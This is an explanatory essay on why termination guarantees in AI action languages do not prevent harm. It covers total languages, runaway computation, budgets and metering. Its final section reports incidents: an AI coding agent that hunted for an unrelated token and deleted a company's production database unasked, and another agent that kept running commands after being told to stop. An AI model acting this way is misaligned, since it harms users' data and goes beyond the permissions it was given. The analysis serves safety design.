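# Why guaranteed termination does not make an AI action language harmless

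## What does it mean for an AI action language to guarantee termination?

An AI system built on a language model produces text. Other software has to carry out that text before it can pay a bill or delete a file, so the text must follow a form that the software can process. An *action language* is the formal language in which an AI system writes commands or programs for other software to execute. (In research on automated planning, the term means a notation for describing how actions change the state of a world.) According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers perform the operation, and the result returns to the model.

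The developers of such a system choose its action language, and they can use that choice as a safeguard. One proposal is to use a *total language*, a programming language in which every valid program finishes. The usual contrast is with a *Turing-complete* language, which can express every computation a computer can perform, and therefore also programs that never stop.

### From single calls to whole programs

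The simplest action language in wide use consists of single tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions, and the model replies with the name of one function and its arguments, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model responds to a question about the weather in Paris by calling `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location. The developer's application executes the call and sends the temperature back to the model. The call contains no "if" or "repeat". *CaveAgent* (2026), a paper that proposes a richer alternative, notes that JSON has no control flow of its own and that each call is an isolated transaction.

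A small plan language allows more. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, designed one for assistants that must handle untrusted emails, web pages and documents. For each request a language model writes one complete plan before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. Each step takes one of six forms:

- `retrieve` loads a stored result from an earlier request.
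- `tool` calls an external tool.
- `q-llm` hands text to a "quarantined" language model, which has no tools and must answer in a declared format.
- `display` shows something to the user.
- `condition` tests a value and runs one of two branches.
- `loop` runs a sub-plan once for each element of a collection.

Conditions use eight fixed operators, such as "equals" and "less than". A step's arguments may contain literal values and references to earlier results, but not arithmetic or functions that the plan defines. Only `tool` steps can produce external side effects.

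General-purpose code removes these restrictions. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets Claude write Python that calls the developer's tools as functions, including inside loops and conditionals. For example, a single script can check whether 20 employees stayed within their budgets and return only the names of those who overspent, whereas a model that makes separate calls would need 20 exchanges.

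This convenience encourages developers to use code. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the same 309 tasks, using both code and JSON calls. Code was at least as accurate for 11 of the models. The other three were older OpenAI models whose longer scripts crashed because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. When a task needed more than about 70 independent calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began dropping JSON calls, while its scripts still covered all 100 in the largest test. The functions were stand-ins that contacted no outside service, so the experiments measured whether a model named the right calls, not what those calls would do. Patel and colleagues still describe JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed agents.

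### An invoice assistant

A small example will serve from here on. An assistant handles a company's invoices and has three commands: `list_invoices()`, `pay(payee, amount)` and `send_email(to, text)`. Its action language also has a "for each" loop over a finite list, and nothing else that repeats. A typical program reads:

```
for each invoice in list_invoices():
    pay(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
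send_email("accounts@example.com", "All invoices paid.")
```

The three commands are *primitives*: operations built into an action language that the program can call but did not define. Each has an *effect*, meaning that it changes the world outside the running program or exchanges information with it. Reading the invoice list is therefore an effect, and so is SPA's `display` step, although Girrens and Wang reserve the phrase "external side effects" for tools. *Pure computation* has no effects and only returns a value; adding up the amounts on a list already in memory would be an example, if the language had addition. The *trace* of a run is the sequence of primitive calls it makes, with their arguments. With two open invoices, the program above produces a trace of four calls: one listing, two payments and one email. The program text does not determine which bank accounts `pay` can reach.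 That depends on what security researchers call capabilities (the references to particular resources that a program holds) and authority (everything it can bring about with them).

### Recognising a program and running it

Computer scientists rank formal languages in more than one way, and discussions of safe languages often confuse two of these rankings. The better known is the *Chomsky hierarchy*, which orders languages by the power of the grammar or machine needed to recognise their sentences, meaning to tell valid strings of symbols from invalid ones. It has four nested levels. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, an article on how people and networks learn artificial grammars, pairs these levels with the machines in this table.

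| Level | Machine that recognises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine: a fixed number of states and no other memory | "ab" repeated one or more times |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton: a finite-state machine with one stack | *n* opening brackets, then *n* closing brackets |
| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton: a Turing machine whose tape grows only in proportion to the input | *n* a's, then *n* b's, then *n* c's |
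| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine: fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape | All programs that eventually stop |

The last example works because a Turing machine can run the program and output "yes" once the program stops. If the program never stops, the machine never outputs an answer.

A finite-state machine cannot check whether arbitrarily nested brackets match. *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, a blog post by the programmer matklad, shows why with a similar case. Suppose a machine with fewer than a million states accepts exactly the strings that have a "1" in the middle and equally many zeros on either side. If it reads a million zeros, a one, and a million more zeros, it must repeat a state during the first million. Adding just enough zeros to that first run for one more lap of the cycle leaves the machine in the same accepting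 state at the end, although the two sides no longer match.

The difference matters in practice because JSON nests brackets inside brackets. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company makes its models produce valid calls. Software turns the developer's description of permitted arguments into a context-free grammar, and after every token (a word or piece of a word) it blocks any next token that would break the grammar. OpenAI preferred this to finite-state methods, which may lose track of matching brackets in deeply nested data. The company also warns that a model can still put wrong values into a well-formed object.

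The difficulty of recognising a valid program does not determine what that program can compute when software executes it. OpenAI's function-calling guide includes a tool named `code_exec`, which accepts any string and runs it as Python. The set of all strings is a regular language, which a one-state machine can recognise by accepting every input, yet Python is Turing-complete. SPA's plans are harder to recognise but can compute less on their own. Its validator must check that a plan defines every variable before using it, and no context-free grammar can express that rule when the supply of variable names is unlimited. The set of valid plans is therefore not context-free, yet a plan cannot add two numbers without help from a tool or the quarantined model.

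Termination is a property of a program's execution, so a grammar can guarantee it only if the designer has also defined what each grammatical form does when it runs.

### Making every program stop

Python programs may run forever, and no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. matklad gives the classic argument. If a function `halts` always answered correctly, a programmer could write a program that takes source text and calls `halts` to check whether the program in that text stops when given its own source as input. The new program would then loop forever if the answer is "stops", and stop otherwise. When it is given its own source text, either answer from `halts` is false. Designers of total languages avoid this problem by leaving out whatever would make an endless program possible, which they can do in several ways.

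The simplest way to guarantee termination is to leave out loops and recursion (functions that call themselves). Each command then runs at most once, so a run can't contain more commands than the program's text. In the extreme case, a program is a single JSON call.

The invoice language and SPA both allow repetition, but only over a finite list. When the interpreter reaches a loop, it computes the list, then runs the body once per element. In SPA the list may come from a tool or from the quarantined model, so the plan's author need not know its length. The length is still fixed before the first pass, and the body cannot extend the list. The proof that such programs stop starts with the innermost loop. Its body contains no loops, so it finishes, and running it *k* times also finishes. The same reasoning then applies to each enclosing loop. matklad gives a numerical version, `LOOP(init, f, n)`,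 which starts from `init` and applies the function `f` exactly `n` times, with no way for `f` to change the count. For instance, `LOOP(x, succ, y)`, where `succ` adds one, computes *x* + *y*.

Recursion is also guaranteed to terminate if each call works on something smaller than the last. A function that totals the invoices can return zero for an empty list, and otherwise add the first amount to the total of the remaining list. It finishes because a finite list eventually runs out of elements. Not every argument has to shrink on every call. matklad discusses a function of two numbers in which each call either lowers the first number, or keeps the first and lowers the second. The second number may become enormous whenever the first one drops, but the function still finishes for every input.

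Types can also enforce termination. In the simplest typed languages, a function cannot take itself as an argument, because its type would have to contain itself. This rules out a well-known way to write an endless loop without a loop keyword. Dhall, a configuration language announced on the blog Haskell for All, relies on a type system that programs cannot bypass, and evaluation in it always halts. A reader of that announcement corrected a common mistake by pointing out that totality is a stronger property than not being Turing-complete. A language whose only instruction is `loop` is far from Turing-complete, but none of its programs ever stops.

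*Metering* counts a program's steps or memory use as it runs and stops it at a fixed limit; matklad suggests an error after a billion steps. This works in any language, including Python, but may stop a program partway through. The invoice program might stop with 40 of 90 invoices paid and no email sent, whereas a total language guarantees that the program runs to its end.

### The condition inside the guarantee

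The language guarantees that every program finishes, provided that every primitive call returns. The invoice loop finishes if `list_invoices()` returns a finite list and every call to `pay` returns. If the bank's server accepts a request and never answers, the program waits on its second line indefinitely, even though the loop is correct. The proofs above concern only the language. They cannot establish that `pay` returns, because the code behind it lies outside the language and may be written in anything.

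Working systems handle this by putting a time limit on tool calls. In Anthropic's version, the Python program pauses at each tool call, and if no result arrives within about four minutes, the call raises a timeout error inside the program. Claude then typically tries the call again. SPA can run a tool inside a container with a time limit, and any tool failure ends the whole request. If every call has a limit, every call ends, so the program will finish. But a timeout means only that no answer came. A bank may have moved the money before the connection failed, and a second attempt would then move it again.

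A termination guarantee covers each program separately, so an agent that keeps writing new terminating programs may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 68 confirmed unbounded loops of this kind in 47 software projects.

### Why designers find the guarantee attractive

Guaranteed termination is appealing partly because an assistant that works unattended should not hang. A guarantee built into the language covers every program the model writes, including those nobody tested. If developers instead rely on a limit in each program, they have to remember to set it.

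Another part comes from a general result that matklad derives from the halting problem. No checker for a Turing-complete language can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program does (as opposed to how its text looks), such as whether it ever pays the same invoice twice. A designer who gives up unbounded loops hopes to gain checks that always reach an answer before anything runs. Girrens and Wang list four aims for their plan language: plans that a checker can verify, a form that models can write reliably, enough expressive power for common tasks, and results that later requests can reuse. Termination follows from restrictions they chose mainly for verification and is not itself one of the aims. Before any tool runs, their checker goes through the plan once, looks at both branches of every condition and the body of every loop, and rejects the plan if private or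 untrusted data could reach a tool whose policy forbids it.

Another, looser intuition is that a less expressive language leaves less room for trouble. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes predefined tool calls as safe because their scope is restricted, and lists the risks of sandboxing (confining a program to an isolated environment) as a drawback of executable code. Guaranteed termination seems to extend the same benefit to programs with loops, so a designer could have some of the convenience of code and keep some of the safety of predefined tool calls.

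## How long can a program run if it must eventually stop?

A total language guarantees that every program finishes, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. Even the invoice language allows very long runs, because one loop can contain another. With 90 open invoices, a loop runs its body 90 times, and a second loop inside it runs its own body 90 × 90 = 8,100 times. Five nested loops run the innermost command 90^5 times, or about 5.9 billion. At a thousand commands per second that takes 68 days, and the program has six lines. (Nested loops can also keep an eBPF program, a small program that Linux checks and then runs inside its kernel, busy for a very long time.)

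The invoice language can't add two numbers or build a new list. In languages with those abilities, a much shorter program can run far longer.

### Dhall and the Ackermann function

Dhall, the total configuration language mentioned earlier, has numbers, lists and functions. Its author concedes, in Haskell for All's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), that totality provides few safety guarantees by itself. A compact Dhall function can take longer than the age of the universe to evaluate. (The author has other reasons for advertising totality.) The post even supplies a ready-made culprit, a Dhall version of the Ackermann function, which has this standard definition:

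```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m - 1, 1)              if m > 0
A(m, n) = A(m - 1, A(m, n - 1))    if m > 0 and n > 0
```

This is the kind of two-number function described earlier, so its evaluation always ends. Unfolding the last line shows how the values grow, since A(*m*, *n*) is the result of applying the function in the row above *n* + 1 times, starting from 1.

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
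|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| m = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| m = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| m = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| m = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 |

A(4, 2) is a number with 19,729 digits. The only arithmetic in the definition is adding one, so a direct evaluation needs at least about A(4, 2) additions. A computer making a billion additions per second since the Big Bang would have made roughly 4 × 10^26, a number with 27 digits.

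Dhall has no recursion, so a programmer can't write the three equations directly, but two counted loops can do the same job. The inner loop applies one row's function *n* + 1 times, and the outer loop runs *m* times, each time turning one row's function into the next. Each loop's count is fixed before it starts. The explosive growth comes from the outer loop, because it passes a function rather than a number from one round to the next.

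### Growth by doubling

Neil Mitchell's post at dotat.at needs much less machinery. Mitchell had worked on three languages whose designers first banned recursion and unbounded loops, and later added recursion after all. His example is a function that joins a list to itself:

```
double xs = xs ++ xs
```

Ten calls turn a list of one item into a list of 2^10 = 1,024 items, and 273 calls give 2^273 items, or about 10^82. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms. No computer would get that far, since 40 calls produce more than a trillion items and exhaust the memory of ordinary machines.

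A reader's comment under the post shows how to grow faster still, by nesting the doublings:

```
double1 xs = double  (double  xs)     four times as long
double2 xs = double1 (double1 xs)     16 times as long
double3 xs = double2 (double2 xs)     256 times as long
```

Each new line squares the factor, so the *k*-th line multiplies the length by 2^(2^*k*). The eighth gives 2^256, about 10^77, and the ninth gives 2^512, about 10^154, so ten short definitions now multiply the length by more than 273 calls did.

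Programmers in restricted languages have a legitimate reason to build such lists. When they can't predict how long a loop must run, they make a list that is surely long enough and loop over it. Mitchell points out that this can make ordinary programs slower. QuickSort, a standard sorting method, needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons on average and *n*² in the worst case. A programmer who first builds a list of *n*² items makes the program use worst-case time and memory on every run. For a million items, that means a list of a trillion entries where about 20 million comparisons would normally be enough. One commenter objected that the loop could stop early if the language produced the list one item at a time. Mitchell replied that one of his three languages did so, but the other two did use that much time and memory.

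### Functions that repeat functions

All the nested doublings follow one pattern, which a language with functions as values can express directly:

```
twice f x = f (f x)
```

Here `twice double` is the same as `double1`. `twice` can also take a copy of itself as its argument, so `twice twice double` calls `double` four times. With three copies of `twice` the count is 2^4 = 16, with four it is 2^16 = 65,536, and with five it is 2^65536. Each extra `twice` adds a level to a tower of exponents. A type system that forbids functions from taking themselves as arguments does not prevent this, because each copy of `twice` can have its own type.

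The simply typed lambda calculus is a minimal language with such types. Its programs, or terms, contain only variables, function definitions and function calls. It has no built-in numbers, lists, loops or recursion, and evaluation always reaches a final result, the term's normal form. Richard Statman proved in 1979 that evaluation can nevertheless be extraordinarily expensive. Nguyễn (2023), in *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, states the theorem for the problem of deciding whether two terms have the same normal form. The definitions it needs are short. Let

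```
T(0, n)     = n
T(k + 1, n) = 2^T(k, n)
```

so that T(*k*, *n*) is a tower of *k* twos with *n* at the top. A problem is *elementary* if some algorithm solves it in time T(*k*, P(*n*)), where *n* is the size of the input, P is a polynomial and *k* is a fixed number. Statman's theorem is that no fixed *k* is enough for this problem. One way to solve it is to evaluate both terms and compare the results, so evaluation can't be elementary either. The theorem covers every possible algorithm, which means that a cleverer interpreter would not help. Nguyễn also proves that the problem stays this hard when the only question is whether a program evaluates to "true", even in a restricted fragment that researchers call the safe lambda calculus.

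These are worst cases. Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs, regularly carry out a more general version of the same comparison. The types in a term also limit how long it can run. Nguyễn gives an evaluation method whose tower is no higher than the most deeply nested function type it has to handle. A better measure is the *order* of a type. Plain values have order 0, functions of plain values have order 1, functions that take those functions as arguments have order 2, and so on. For terms that return true or false, types up to order 4 allow exponential time, and types up to order 6 allow doubly exponential time. A designer who wants short runs would therefore have to restrict the use of functions as arguments much more than termination requires.

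### Why a total language excludes so little

The programs so far have only wasted time, but programs in a total language can also do useful work while they run. matklad presents a theorem that makes this precise for a class of functions much weaker than Dhall's.

The *primitive recursive* functions take natural numbers and return a natural number. A programmer builds them from the constant zero and `succ`, which adds one, by selecting arguments, feeding the result of one function into another, and using the counted loop `LOOP(init, f, n)` from the previous section. matklad adds `pred`, which subtracts one and leaves zero unchanged, to make subtraction easier. These are the only tools, so every such function terminates. Multiplication is a loop of additions, and powers are a loop of multiplications. Applying "two to the power of" twice gives 2^(2^*n*). But the loops can pass only numbers from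 one step to the next, not functions, and the Ackermann function eventually outgrows every function they can compute.

Suppose a primitive recursive function B gives an upper limit on the number of steps a Turing machine takes on each input. Then the function the machine computes is also primitive recursive. The proof of this theorem translates the machine into a counted loop.

1. **Describe the machine with three numbers.** The first is the number of its current state. The other two hold the tape, cut in two at the reading head. If the tape contains only zeros and ones, each half is a binary number whose last digit is the symbol nearest the cut. The remainder after division by two reveals that symbol, halving removes it, and doubling makes room for a new one.
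2. **Pack the three numbers into one.** The triple (*a*, *b*, *c*) becomes 2^*a* × 3^*b* × 5^*c*, so (1, 2, 3) becomes 2,250. To recover *a*, a loop looks for the highest power of two that divides the packed number. The packed number itself is a safe limit for that search.
3. **Write one step of the machine as a function.** The machine has finitely many rules, so a finite chain of "if" tests covers them. Arithmetic can express "if": when *c* is 1 or 0, the sum *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b* equals *a* or *b*. The resulting function, `step`, turns one packed number into the next. Once the machine has halted, `step` returns the number it received.
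4. **Repeat the step often enough.** `LOOP(start, step, B(input))` runs the machine for as many steps as it could possibly need. It halts somewhere along the way, and the surplus rounds change nothing. Unpacking the last number gives the contents of the tape, and with them the answer.

The limit B can be as large as 2^(2^*n*), and most practical algorithms finish far sooner. A total language with arithmetic and counted loops therefore excludes almost no computation that anyone would wait for. Trying every 56-bit encryption key, for example, is a counted loop of 2^56 rounds. The language does exclude programs that run forever and programs that take absurdly long. matklad argues that neither exclusion helps much in practice, because a user can't tell a program that never stops from one that stops after a billion years.

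### Blowups in data files and search patterns

Some formats are too weak to count as programming languages, yet a short input can still take enormous amounts of time and memory to process. XML, a text format for documents and data, lets a file define abbreviations, which the parser replaces with the text they stand for. The "billion laughs" file defines one abbreviation as "lol" and then nine more, each consisting of ten copies of the one before. The file is smaller than a kilobyte, but expanding the last abbreviation produces a billion copies of "lol", which fill about three gigabytes.

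In 2019 the same trick worked against Kubernetes, widely used software for running applications on clusters of computers. Kubernetes accepts YAML, a configuration format in which a file can label a value and refer back to it. OSV's *GHSA-74fp-r6jw-h4mp* (2023) reproduces the malicious file. One line lists the word "web" nine times, and each of the next eight lines contains nine references to the line before it. When expanded, the last line contains 9^9 = 387,420,489 copies of the word. Such a file could exhaust the processor or memory of the API server, the component that receives every request to change the cluster. The expansion is finite because each line refers only to an earlier one, although the advisory's title uses the term "unbounded recursion". According to CIRCL's *CVE-2019-11253* (2019), the default settings before version 1.14.0 let even anonymous users send such requests. A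 parser can avoid the problem by storing each list once and pointing to it nine times.

The best-documented case involves a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. On 2 July 2019, Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects the traffic of many websites, deployed a new firewall rule worldwide. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, reports that one regular expression in the rule exhausted every processor core that handled web traffic. Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic, and the outage lasted 27 minutes. The rule was running in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the servers still had to match the pattern against real requests.

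The slow part of the pattern was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which matches any characters, then any characters again, then an equals sign, then any characters. Cloudflare's engine worked by *backtracking*. It follows one possible match at a time, and when that fails, returns to the most recent choice and takes the next option. The two `.*` at the start can divide the text between them in many ways, and the engine tries these one by one. Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps for the string `x=x`, 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three, and 555 with twenty. If *n* is the number of x's after the sign, the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15 gives exactly these four counts, so the work grows with the square of the length. A string of twenty x's with no equals sign takes 4,067 steps, because the engine has to try every possibility before it fails.

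Other patterns take exponential time. One is `(aa*)*`, which Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024) compare with the quadratic-time `a*a*` in *SoK*, a review of research on these slowdowns. The pattern `(aa*)*` matches any number of groups, each made of one or more a's. If the text is thirty a's followed by a "b", no grouping can match all of it, but a backtracking engine must try them all before it fails. A group can either end or continue at each of the 29 gaps between neighbouring a's, so there are 2^29 = 536,870,912 groupings. Every further "a" doubles the number. *Efficiency of regular expressions* (2011) cites an example by the programmer Russ Cox in which the language Perl takes a minute on a string of 29 characters, while another engine is about a million times faster.

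The faster method dates from 1968, when Ken Thompson described an engine that reads the text once and tracks every state the pattern's finite-state machine could be in. Routes that lead to the same state merge, so the engine does at most a fixed amount of work per character, which depends on the pattern, and the total work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Both `a*a*` and `(aa*)*` describe the same simple set of strings, and this kind of engine handles both quickly. The exponential running time came from the slower algorithm, and the notation's limited power did not prevent it.

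### Two remedies

Blocking inputs that have caused trouble before is unreliable, as *Inputs of Coma*, by Chang, Jiang and colleagues, shows with the file server wu-ftpd. A request containing a long row of asterisks could keep the server's processor fully busy, so the developers added a check that reduced consecutive asterisks to one. Chang and colleagues then found that asterisks separated by opening braces got past the check and occupied the patched server for up to ten minutes. In both cases, the server was matching patterns exactly as its programmers had written it to do.

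matklad names two approaches that do limit running time. Designers can make processing linear by construction, so that the work is proportional to the input in an obvious way. Thompson's method achieves this for regular expressions, and Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the standard engines of Go and Rust use it. It requires giving up some features. Many engines let a pattern demand that the text repeat an earlier part of itself, for instance, and no finite-state machine can check that in general. The JavaScript engine V8 gained a linear matcher in 2020, but it falls back on backtracking for patterns that need such features, and the server platform Node.js leaves the new matcher off by default. An action language could get a similar guarantee by forbidding loops inside loops and any command that makes a list longer. The invoice program with its single loop already behaves this way.

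The alternative is metering, which doesn't restrict how programs are written. PHP and Perl put counters in their regular-expression engines, while C# and Ruby offer time limits. Cloudflare chose both remedies after its outage. Some weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed the firewall's guard against excessive processor use during a rewrite meant to reduce processor use. They restored the guard and scheduled a move to an engine with guaranteed running times.

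Metering works as well for a Turing-complete language as for a total one, because the interpreter only counts steps and stops the program at the limit, whether or not it would ever have finished. A metered run is `LOOP(start, step, N)`, as in the proof above, except that `N` is a budget chosen in advance instead of a limit calculated from the input. With a step limit, every Python run therefore ends within a known number of steps, whereas Dhall on its own guarantees only that every run ends. Some blockchains run Turing-complete programs this way and charge a fee for each step.

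When a meter stops a pure computation, only the answer and the time already spent are lost, but stopping a program with effects may leave a task half done, as in the earlier invoice example. The meter must also count more steps for operations that handle more data. If each call of `double` counted as one step, a program could fill memory with a trillion items in only 40 steps.

### A cost budget in use

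Kubernetes administrators can write rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL) that the API server checks before it accepts a change. A typical rule requires that the number of running copies of an application stay between a minimum and a maximum. CEL is not Turing-complete, but nested list operations can take exponential time in the length of the expression, although Google, which publishes CEL, describes it as evaluating in linear time. For example, `[0,1].all(x, x < 2)` tests whether both elements of a list are less than 2. Replacing `x < 2` with another such test doubles the number of comparisons, so an expression with twenty levels, which fits in fewer than 300 characters, evaluates the innermost comparison 2^20 = 1,048,576 times.

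The API server therefore measures the work in every expression in units that do not depend on the hardware or its current load. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a simple comparison counts as 1 unit and writing out a list as at least 40. Matching a regular expression counts as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, which is the worst case for the engine that Kubernetes uses. The server can use this simple formula only because the engine is designed to run in linear time, without backtracking. The source code documented in pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2024) sets a budget of 1,000,000 units for a single evaluation, or about a tenth of a second, and 10,000,000 units for all the rules that apply to one custom object, or about one second. The comparisons alone in the twenty-level expression would exceed the smaller budget. When an expression runs out of budget, the server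 halts it and returns an error.

Kubernetes combines the meter with a check in advance. Because CEL has no unbounded loops, software can calculate the most computation an expression could require from its text and the maximum size of its inputs. Kubernetes (2022) explains that the server refuses to store certain rules if this estimate is too high. A rule that compares every item in a list with every other item will often fail the check if the list has no maximum length, and declaring a maximum usually solves the problem. In the conference talk *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget*, Speed (2024) warned that people writing rules can easily go over the limit. The meter is still necessary because a rule that passes the advance check can still require too much computation on an unusually large list.

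A budget limits only the operations that are counted against it. CEL rules in Kubernetes can check whether a user has permission to do something, and developers deliberately made each such query count for a large amount, 350,000 units. A budget of 10,000,000 should then allow 28 of them, but a developer reported on GitHub that 29 queries in a test did not reach the limit. One component of the server had never connected the code that counts units for library functions, so only the ordinary steps around the queries were counted. An action language with a budget carries the same risk each time its designers add a primitive, because the interpreter can count its own steps but not the work done behind a call.

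## How much damage can one terminating command do?

A step budget limits how much a program computes, but a destructive command may need almost no computation. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, which also deleted the backups. The agent did this with one request, in a language that has no loops.

### The PocketOS deletion

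Most details about what the agent did come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

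Railway accepts such requests only with a token, a secret string that works like a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned that it could also delete data. The agent sent it along with this statement:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
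```

Railway's server deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, in nine seconds by Crane's count. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted along with the live data. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. On Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

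Railway confirmed the central facts on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and explains that the server treated it like any other request with a valid token. The token had the widest scope Railway offers, which covers everything in a customer's account.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one workspace or one project did exist, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both men may have a point, because the narrower tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where the holder can act but not which operations it can perform. A token for the live project might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

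A day after the deletion, Crane believed that the recent data might be lost for good. But Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as a data-centre fire, and it used them to recover the database. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and the data apparently came back in full. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

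Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS for giving critical work to a kind of software known to depart from its instructions. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it answered that it had guessed only staging would be affected and had not checked. Language models write such explanations afterward, from the conversation so far, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

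The command was much more dangerous than it had to be because Railway erased a volume immediately when the deletion came through its programming interface. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the customer could undo the deletion during that time. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface. If an agent sent the same statement today, the customer would have two days to undo the deletion.

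### A language without loops

The statement is written in GraphQL, a language in which programs request data from online services or ask them to change it. Byron (2025), in *Announcing the September 2025 Edition of the GraphQL Specification*, describes it as infrastructure for companies from startups to large enterprises. A request lists the *fields* it wants, and the service runs a function of its own for each field. The following request asks for a project's name and for the identifier and size of each of its volumes:

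```
{ project(id: "7") { name  volumes { id  size } } }
```

If the project has five volumes, the service looks up `id` and `size` five times. The invoice language repeats work in the same way. A GraphQL request can't use "while" loops, do arithmetic or define functions.

Recursion could still occur through *fragments*, named groups of fields that a request can reuse. If a fragment contained itself, the server could go on expanding it forever. To prevent this, the *NoFragmentCyclesRule* in GraphQL.js, the JavaScript implementation, forbids any chain of fragments that leads back to its start. According to its documentation, the rule is also needed because the data may contain cycles. For example, a person's friends have friends who include that person, and a self-referring fragment could follow these links forever. Once a server has replaced every fragment with its contents, the request is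 a finite tree of fields. The request's text fixes the depth of this tree, so execution finishes if every function behind a field returns.

In the GraphQL specification, queries, which read data, and mutations, which change it, each produce a single response. *Subscriptions* are the exception. With a subscription, the service sends a message whenever something happens, such as someone posting in a chat room, and this stream of messages may never end.

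As with other terminating languages, a short request can require a lot of computation. Suppose a request defines sixteen fragments, and each one except the last uses the next one twice, under two different fields. If the request uses the first fragment once, the server has to expand 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^15 = 65,535 uses. Contentful announced in *Upcoming Limit for Expanded GraphQL Fragment Spreads* that from October 2026 its servers would refuse any request with more than 40,000 expanded uses.

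The deletion would have passed any such limit, since it had one field and no fragments. Under GraphQL's specification, a mutation's top-level fields are expected to have side effects and the server must run them one after another, but each service decides what those effects are. A GraphQL server can check that the field `volumeDelete` exists and that its argument has the right type. Railway's code made deleting a volume also delete its backups, with no way to undo it.

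### What the single statement does not explain

The deletion took one statement, but the agent needed more than GraphQL to carry it out. It had to search files for a token, and it sent the request with `curl`, a command-line program for contacting web servers. It had general access to a *shell*, the command language through which users control a computer, and shell languages are Turing-complete. If the agent had been able to write only GraphQL, and its developers had given it no token for Railway, it could not have deleted the volume.

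The incident is therefore good evidence that the decisive step needs no loop, but weaker evidence about how often an agent confined to a loop-free language would reach that step. The search for the token did not require much computing power either, because a "for each" loop can go through a finite set of files. (The next section argues more generally that harm does not depend on loops.) The agent did need permission to read those files and to contact Railway. If a developer had built the same token into a GraphQL tool, the agent would not have had to search for it.

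Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own connection for AI tools, where users choose which projects an agent can reach. He also says its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But `volumeDelete` was a predefined operation too, so whether the tools prevent this depends on what each one does.

### Other incidents

Crane's post lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent did damage. In one, which he dates to December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. During the same episode, it deleted files and terminated processes. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from changing anything until the user approves. In another case, a user asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, the operating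 system, applications and personal data.

In both cases, the commands that did the damage deleted files. A shell can delete a folder and everything below it with one command, so neither agent needed to write a loop, although Crane does not give the exact commands. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that its user had made for another purpose, whereas an agent on someone's own computer normally already has that person's permissions. Crane's summaries of the two file-deletion cases are second-hand, and he wrote them while arguing against Cursor, so they are weaker evidence than his account of his own company.

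ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes an older failure, in the automated order-taking system that McDonald's began testing with IBM in 2021. Customers posted stories of ice cream topped with bacon and of orders for hundreds of chicken nuggets, and McDonald's ended the trial after three years. Even hundreds of repeated additions could do little damage, because the system could only add food to an order and a person at the counter could cancel it.

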